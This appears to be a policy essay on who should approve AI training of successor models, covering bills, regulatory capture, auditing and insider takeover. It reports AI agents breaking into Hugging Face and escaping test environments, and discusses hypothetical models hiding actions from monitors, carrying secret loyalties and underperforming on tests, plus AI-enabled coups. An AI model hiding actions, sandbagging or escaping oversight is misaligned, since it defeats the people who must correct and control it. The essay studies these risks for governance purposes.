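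Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority vote. If the staff could not show that the next step was safe enough, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible with current science, so she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. She wants the board to set numerical limits on risk, much as American regulators require reactor designers to show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate such a number for AI.

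She suggests modelling appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members with Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. A supermajority on a five-member board is at least four votes, so one party's members could not approve a run alone, but any two members could block one. Her paper does not discuss how a president could remove members, which may matter as much to the board's independence as how they are appointed.

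A training run would be far easier to stop than to start. Any member of the technical staff could halt one at once, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. If lower levels could not agree, the board would decide whether to resume. This asymmetry makes sense if the main danger is a runaway model, but it also lets a saboteur or a nervous employee interrupt the work. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits that risk.

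She tries to limit the board's power by restricting it to technical safety. The board could stop a model, but it would have no say in how the government used that model or negotiated with other countries. She admits that technical and political judgments are hard to separate, because members who fear falling behind a rival state may accept more risk without meaning to. In a single project, the board would have no competing developers to oversee, so it could not make one company rich by delaying another. But if the government had shut down or absorbed every other developer, a refusal would halt all of the country's frontier development.

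### Plans without a licence

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want to prepare for a slowdown without creating a licensing body. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose first defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer passed that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The researchers are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. One of their criteria for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

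The worry is reasonable, but incentives may not avoid the problem. Mild incentives would do little to restrain a developer that expected to gain a decisive lead. If incentives were strong enough to restrain it, whoever judged that a company had crossed the threshold, or that a project was too risky, would hold much of the power of a licensing official. The plan's outline doesn't specify who would make these judgments.

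For now, Fist and colleagues want Congress to require more information. They point to two federal bills from mid-2026 that would cover models that companies keep in-house. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Neither requirement gives anyone a veto, but an approving body would need this information to use one well.

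OpenAI has called for developers to produce safety cases before frontier training continues, as its own staff already do. This resembles the Hastings-Woodhouse design on paper, but a safety case restrains a developer only if someone is willing and able to reject it. Two members of the Hastings-Woodhouse board could reject one, whereas at OpenAI the decision belongs to its leadership. A weak safety case there would stop a run only if the executives who wanted the model were willing to reject the case.

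Amodei's embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside a company and see what it is doing before the public does. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive both called in September for on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. METR's autumn stay at Anthropic shows the limits of such access, since the company could redact the evidence and ignore the conclusions. Amodei's November framework would go further by letting regulators block training. Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, calls inspectors an excellent first step. He also wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and warns against shielding them from liability in return.

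Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, opposes imposing standards for now. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in February 2026, he argues that officials don't know enough to design good standards and would probably make safety worse by trying. He also argues that more advanced AI will change what standards can achieve and what people want from them, so rules written early could soon look misguided. He would continue to trust the companies, but have private auditors check that they follow their published safety policies. His model is financial auditing, where private firms check companies' accounts under public oversight. He puts the average fee for those audits at less than 0.1% of a company's revenue.

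Ball's doubts about official competence apply to every proposal that asks a regulator to judge whether a training run is safe. They count less against a simple rule such as a fixed waiting period, which takes little expertise to apply. He also wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the case for trusting companies has weakened since. An audit might have revealed that a company was not following its policy, but it would not have helped if the policy itself was too weak.

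### How the proposals compare

In the table, "not stated" means that the text or summary described above has no provision on the point.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | Who appoints and removes the decider | Standard | If no decision comes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Work on "advanced" AI, as the secretary defines it | Secretary of a new department | President appoints with Senate consent; president can dismiss | Department's future safety rules, plus a ban on superintelligence | Pause continues until rules exist; no deadline for individual requests stated | Not stated |
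| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 training operations | Developer; Energy Secretary runs the tests | President appoints the secretary with Senate consent; president can dismiss | Taking part and supplying information; no pass mark | Participating developer may release | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse board | Four checkpoints in a model's development | Supermajority of the board | President appoints with Senate consent; removal not stated | Safety case showing acceptable risk | Project stays at the checkpoint | Not stated for board decisions |
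| Fist and colleagues | Automated research passes a danger threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Likelihood of severe risk | Research continues | Not stated |
| OpenAI safety cases | Continued frontier training | Company leadership | Company's board | Evidence of acceptable safety | Training should wait | None needed, since the company decides |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Continuous access to the company | Company; evaluators only report | Company invites the evaluators | Evaluators' judgement | Training continues | None needed, since evaluators cannot refuse |

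The proposals differ most in what happens when the approver makes no decision. Under the Sanders–Casar bill and the Hastings-Woodhouse board, an approver can block a developer by doing nothing. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials must act to restrain a developer, and even then they can fine it only for failing to cooperate.

None of the proposals specifies how a developer could challenge a refusal. American administrative law might let a company sue a federal department, but a frontier model can easily become outdated before a lawsuit ends. Hastings-Woodhouse includes an appeal for employees who think the project is taking too much risk, but not for people who think the board is too cautious.

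### One request under two proposals

Suppose a developer has trained a model, A, with more than 10^26 operations and now wants A to train its successor, B. A would choose the data, write the code, start the jobs and decide when to change the plan, while a few engineers watched.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer would not need anyone's approval to have A train B. The Department of Energy could demand A's weights and test it. If the testers found that A deceives its operators, they would report this and recommend containment measures, but the company could still put A in charge of B's training, because A would never leave the company's custody. The bill's definition of a developer covers anyone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could also demand information about B from the beginning, but it could not stop the run. B could then train a third model, C, on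 the same terms. The ban on deployment would matter only when the company wanted to sell one of the models, and it could still sell the model if it had cooperated with the tests.

Under the Hastings-Woodhouse design, the request would come from a team inside the government project. The board would first vote on whether to use A for this kind of research. It would vote again on whether to give A control of the computing cluster, since that would expand A's permissions. It would then vote on B before pretraining and again afterward. For each vote, the team would have to present a safety case, and a separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. The board might let A design experiments but not start them, or forbid A to change the software that monitors it.

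If an engineer noticed halfway through that A was hiding some of its actions, she could stop the run herself. She might then have an hour to write a report justifying the halt. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for some decisions, including restarting after a pause.

The second process is safer if the board understands what it reads, but the board may not keep up. Ball's conservative forecast is that automated research will produce a noticeably better model every one to two months. With four votes per model, the board would have to judge 24 to 48 safety cases a year, with each model more capable than the last. It would then have to slow the project down, use AI to help examine the cases, or approve some without examining them properly.

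### Where the bills stand after the November elections

None of these bills has become law. In early November the Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

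The elections improved the prospects for regulation in general. Democrats will have the majority in the new Congress, and Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day one". He says it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the Sanders–Casar bill. President Trump remains in office and has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill would need many Republican votes.

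Compulsory testing seems more likely to pass, because it would require less of developers and has sponsors from both parties. It could also pass as part of a broader AI bill from Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, which includes an Energy Department programme of the same name, according to a summary from her office.

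## How could industry capture the approving body?

A government body that approved successor training would oversee companies that have far more money than it does and know more about the technology. A public body is captured when its decisions are steered toward the interests of a regulated industry, or another narrow group, and away from the public purpose. A captured agency would serve the frontier developers that Congress created it to restrain.

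The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can compel and prohibit, and established companies would like to use that power to keep competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now closely associate it with Stigler.

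Stigler's theory makes it easy to call almost any regulation captured. The Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which regulation is captured only if it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). So a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that decisions departed from it, and show that companies deliberately caused this. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by the purposes Congress wrote into law. That would be hard under a licensing law that left an official to decide what counts as "advanced" AI.

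Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. An approving body that gave companies too much leeway but still stopped the most dangerous runs would be only weakly captured, and probably worth keeping.

The strict test works less well as an early warning. If four developers each applied three times a year, the approving body would make only 12 decisions a year, and it could take several years to distinguish favouritism from chance. A single wrong approval in that time could do lasting damage. People designing such a body therefore have to look for the conditions that make capture likely, without waiting for proof that it has happened.

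### Relying on the companies for evidence and staff

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

To judge a training run, an agency would need the developer's test results, access to its models, and engineers to explain them. A company could influence the decision without lying, by choosing which tests to run or answering only the questions it was asked. The agency might also need the company's computers. METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also used a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack. METR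 later helped expose flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, so the credits evidently didn't keep it quiet. But an agency that depended on such help would have trouble investigating a company that refused it.

Outside experts may have ties to the industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known proposal for basing AI policy on scientific evidence and found that five of its 17 authors had for-profit affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. This doesn't show that the affiliations changed the recommendations, but officials reading the proposal would not have known to take them into account.

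An approving body would also compete with developers for the few people who understand frontier training. Its officials might go easy on companies they hope to work for. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic the following year. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, and an agency that refused to hire from the industry would probably have too little expertise.

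Research on other agencies gives mixed results on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US financial markets regulator and found evidence that the prospect of a private job made them more aggressive on average, perhaps because winning cases showed off their skills. An official approving training runs would be more like a patent examiner, since both decide on applications from possible employers. The official would also have far fewer employers to choose from in frontier AI.

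### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the essay at length. The FAA's record includes many years of very safe flying, but also one of the best-documented failures of an approval system.

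The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees checked parts of the company's own designs on the FAA's behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346 people.

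The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee published its investigation of the plane's approval in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he judged catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

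Boeing also had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A deceived agency is not necessarily captured, because its officials may have been trying to serve the public. But the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request on other safety questions, which is closer to what Carpenter and Moss describe. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

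Like the FAA, a new AI agency would be tempted to delegate because the company's engineers know the product best. It would also start with much less expertise than the FAA had. The crashes exposed the FAA's mistakes within two years of the 737 MAX entering service, but a flaw in a model that a company uses only internally could stay hidden while the model helps train its successors.

### How capture can lead to refusals

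Capture can make approval too easy, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows, but it can also make approval too hard for companies that threaten the incumbents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules that are beneficial overall can reduce competition. Large drug companies can much more easily pay for the trials that US law requires than small ones can. American bank rules adopted after the financial crisis were meant to make banking safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

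Suppose preparing applications to an AI approval agency cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Incumbents could widen this gap by persuading the agency to adopt their security systems or testing methods as the minimum standard. They might sincerely believe in those standards, which would make it harder to prove the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

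Waiting would also hurt a newcomer more. An incumbent whose next model is under review can keep doing research with its last approved one, while a newcomer may have no comparable model of its own. Legislators can lighten this burden by exempting smaller companies, as California's SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. But exempting small companies from approval would also let one with an unusually efficient method train a dangerous model.

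Fear of blame can make officials approve products too slowly or too quickly. People harmed by a dangerous product are easy to identify, while those who would have benefited from a product that never arrived usually don't know it. An official who wants to avoid scandal may therefore be too slow to approve newcomers with no track record, which helps incumbents. In AI, however, an official might face more blame for delay, especially if a foreign rival pulled ahead during a review. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a different reason to avoid delay, because the law required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

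Drug regulation offers some evidence of how pressure for speed affects approvals. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Agency staff disputed some of the data. If the finding holds, a deadline meant to stop officials from blocking companies through inaction could push them to approve products they had not finished checking.

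A captured agency could approve established developers too quickly, because it knows their staff and trusts their tests, while asking newcomers for more studies than it needs. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. To detect the bias, an outsider would have to compare how the agency treated established developers and newcomers that submitted similar evidence, and that evidence would probably be confidential.

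### Influence on AI policy so far

No agency yet has the power to approve training runs, so research on AI can only examine how companies influence the people who write the rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals.

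The interviews show what informed people believed at the time, but a sample of 17 cannot show how often these methods work. The interviews also predate Amodei's June 2026 essay, in which he called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for blocking the release of those that fail. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines a less visible kind of influence, in which legislators adopt the industry's view of the public interest without any explicit bargain. Its evidence is 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Testimony can show which assumptions were common, but it is harder to show that legislators got them from companies, since the two groups may hold the same view for different reasons.

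Election spending is easier to measure. In 2026, two networks of super PACs backed opposing approaches to AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* cites federal records showing $125 million behind it. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Scripps News reports that the rival network's Public First Action group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go toward elections, so the $80 million overstates what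 the network had for campaigns.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's estimate that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a victory for the broader case against regulation. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

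This spending was a poor investment if it was meant to win seats. It may still make legislators wary of opposing the industry, since few candidates want to face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. It also shows that the industry is divided on regulation, which makes the simplest version of capture less likely. Companies may have more success after an agency exists, when Congress confirms its leaders and sets its budget, because voters who care about AI in an election may pay little attention to confirmations and budgets.

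### Who pays for verification in California?

California has begun building a system of private AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising these auditors and the procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire them, and an unfavourable assessment does not block anything. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

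The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give its report to the company and keep its records for ten years. The law does not require the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. The state can investigate misconduct by auditors and remove them from the register.

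Under both laws, the company under review may pay the reviewer. SB 813 limits payment to reasonable market rates and forbids making it depend on the result, but an auditor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is critical. Losing a client would be serious because there are only a handful of frontier developers to work for.

A field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this fear matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck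 some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Judging an AI model is also much harder than measuring smoke, so a biased auditor has more room to explain away bad results.

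AB 1405 is stricter about people who move from a company to its auditor than about people who move the other way. An auditor cannot assign someone to an audit if they held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months. The auditor's employees can't seek or accept a job at the company while they are working on the audit, but they can afterward, so an employee could finish a lenient report and start work there the next week. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have made them wait 12 months.

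SB 813 changed even more on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 version would have let private organisations certify models and required courts to presume that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. A later version would have created a state commission to set standards, with two of its seven seats reserved for AI businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this gave too much authority to seven people who could not have all the expertise they needed. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

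Industry groups opposed the commission before it was dropped from the bill, but that doesn't prove they caused its removal. The bill also lost a legal protection that would have been very valuable to developers. At most, this looks like weak capture, in which the public still gains some useful auditing rules. The arrangement would become more dangerous if a future law required a favourable audit before successor training could begin, because auditors paid by the companies they audit would then hold part of the approval authority.

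### When companies support regulation

A company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law serves the company rather than the public, though some critics treat it as a sign of this. A company may support a rule that both protects the public and helps its business. Anthropic has argued that a developer that pauses alone falls behind, so Anthropic could sincerely want a law that makes everyone pause. A drug company might likewise support safety trials because competitors' dangerous products damage trust in its own.

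Industry positions on 2026 legislation also fit poorly with a simple story of capture. By the July hearing, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had registered support for SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the trade group TechNet opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed Illinois's bill, which is stricter in that it requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year and lets the state's attorney general see the reports. Anthropic has also proposed paying evaluators from public money or a pooled fund so that they don't depend on any one developer, which would be safer than what California adopted.

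Still, Anthropic's support for the law doesn't prove good intentions. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants would bind Anthropic, but a wait that applies equally to everyone also helps whoever is ahead stay ahead. The specific terms the company asks for would be more revealing, such as an exemption for its existing models, a testing standard that only it can meet, or a say in choosing the evaluators. If it repeatedly won such terms and they harmed the public, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than its support for the law.

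## How could insiders take over the approval process?

An insider is someone whose legitimate role gives them access to the approval process, its evidence or the systems that enforce its decisions, such as a test engineer, a chief executive or a government official. Insiders already have the access they need, whereas a company that wants to capture an agency has to influence officials who don't work for it. Some insiders might misuse their access for money or power, and others because they sincerely believe that a refusal is wrong and that the delay would do their company or country too much harm.

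### The people an honest approval depends on

The approval process depends on four groups doing their jobs honestly. Testers measure what the developer's current model can do and how it behaves. Other staff use the results to write a safety case for the next training run. Someone with authority reads the safety case and signs the decision. Engineers who control the computing then start the run or hold it back, and enforce any conditions.

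Suppose tests show that a model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it, and the official whose approval is required would refuse to let it help train a successor. An insider who wants the training run to go ahead could take control of the decision by replacing that official or changing the rules on who may approve it. The insider could also corrupt the evidence, for example by leaving the worrying tests out of the safety case, so that the official approves the run in good faith. Or the insider could ignore the refusal and start the run anyway, perhaps by calling it a routine experiment.

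Corrupting the evidence is probably the hardest method for outsiders to detect. People notice when an official is replaced, and a large unauthorised run uses chips and electricity that somebody has to account for. But an approval based on a false safety case still has a valid signature and a complete file. This method also requires less seniority, since one tester may be able to do it alone. Protecting the official from dismissal wouldn't help, because even an honest official would be relying on false evidence.

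Someone with the same access could also stop a run that ought to go ahead. For example, a tester at a government agency could exaggerate a danger to hold back one developer while its rival carried on.

### Skipped, rushed and misreported reviews

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, once shared a Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it.

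Microsoft ran the search engine, so it could start the test whatever the safety board thought, without taking over the board. The change may also have been easy to miss, because adding a new model to an existing test looks much less like a launch. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor in 2023 that the company had been testing a chat feature in India with earlier models since late 2020.

OpenAI's own directors did not know exactly what the joint board had done. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them about the test in India.

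Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another such episode under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati now runs a competing AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether her account is accurate. If it is, the deception required no access to the tests, and a colleague could have exposed it only by asking the lawyers directly.

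Pressure can weaken evidence without anyone lying. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites a Washington Post report that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. An OpenAI representative replied that the testing team had the full support of top executives. According to the Sun Journal, the representative added that they had agreed to launch an earlier, already-tested version if anything alarming turned up. A fallback like that helps because it makes bad news easier to report.

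Staff can also raise concerns without changing anything. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that employees warned in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their testing environment. These allegations have not been proven.

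No one took over the approval of successor training in any of these cases, and no such takeover appears to be publicly documented. That is only slightly reassuring, because the existing approval processes are inside companies that publish little about them. The known cases involve tests and releases, and most of the people accused of bypassing or misreporting a review were near the top of their companies.

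### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but most of the staff threatened to leave. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, employees and Microsoft pressed the directors to rehire him. He returned within five days.

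Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But the directors had not won over the people who would have to carry out the decision. Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, pressed them to justify it more fully. She later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Each side could therefore see the other as the faction taking over.

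The dispute was not about a training run. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Staff might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence of danger. Still, a board that blocked a major run would face similar pressure, because employees with shares and investors with billions at stake would lose money. The board would need enough support inside the company to maintain its refusal when employees threatened to leave.

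OpenAI has since restructured, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, the former US AI Safety Institute official, who joined in September. The overlap between the boards makes another public split less likely, but it also makes the Foundation less likely to refuse something the company badly wants.

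### Lessons from other high-security organisations

Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford have studied insiders in places with long experience of security, including nuclear facilities and the armed forces. Their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) uses past failures to show that organisations tend to assume serious insider threats happen elsewhere. They trust background checks too much, and miss warning signs because colleagues explain them away or have reasons not to report them. They also plan for a single traitor, although insiders sometimes conspire, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984.

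Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that staff follow security rules, since people take shortcuts when rules slow their work. AI companies are especially prone to this because they compete on speed. A researcher who shares a password to save time may unintentionally let someone else corrupt an approval. Rules that require several people to consent work only if those people are unlikely to collude.

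Much security advice assumes that an organisation's leaders want to protect it from dishonest employees. In the OpenAI cases, the allegations were about the chief executive. A chief executive can replace the head of security, ask for an exemption from monitoring or decide who investigates a complaint. An approval process that relies on the company's leaders to police insiders therefore has little protection against those leaders.

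### Automation and the number of people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how insiders could use advanced AI to seize power over a whole country. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The three researchers argue that AI able to replace these people would remove that limit, and they identify three risk factors:

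- An AI workforce could openly obey one leader or a small group.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

These risks can reinforce one another. An executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until governments and armies were using systems that served the executive. If few people still worked on training, the loyalty might go unnoticed. The executive could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, which would hide its real abilities from outsiders.

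An approving body would therefore have to examine early models used only inside the company. If it waited until a model was plainly dangerous, the systems writing the safety case might already be loyal to someone else. In the earlier example, where model A trains its successor B, A might also run B's tests and draft B's safety case. Whoever secretly controlled A could then influence both B and the evidence about it.

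Taking over the approval process is much easier when fewer people have to cooperate. Suppose an insider needs n people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, independently of the others. The chance that everyone cooperates is 0.9^n, which is about 0.5% for 50 people, 59% for five and 90% for one. These figures are illustrative, and real people don't decide independently. An executive would choose likely accomplices, while one resignation might encourage others to speak up.

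AI systems could refuse too. Forethought's researchers want developers to train AI systems not to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But a thousand copies of one model are a much weaker check than a thousand people, because the copies share their training and would mostly make the same choice. Companies also keep versions with few safety restrictions for internal use, and these might not refuse an insider who has access to them.

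If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work in November 2023, the employees' threat to leave would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on who controlled the computers. Automation would therefore help a board that controlled the systems, but hurt one that had only legal authority while the chief executive held the passwords.

The coup report relies mainly on reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has staged such a coup. Its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than anything available when it was published in April 2025. According to the report, inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at that time. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces an interview with Davidson, gives an estimated 10% likelihood of such a coup over the next 30 years. This estimate is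 a judgement, and reasonable people could choose quite different numbers.

A human coup would probably make a takeover by AI easier. Someone seizing power against most people's wishes would have to give AI systems a great deal of control, with few humans willing to help supervise them. This weakens an argument some critics make against prioritizing the prevention of human coups. They argue that if an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a takeover by a person, a human coup that ended the race between developers might prevent something worse.

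Critics also worry that a leader could use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of supervising AI companies. This is a serious problem for any approving body, because measures that stop one faction from taking control could also protect a faction that already has it. The report recommends spreading authority over AI development among several institutions, including courts and legislatures. This reduces the danger only if those institutions stay independent.

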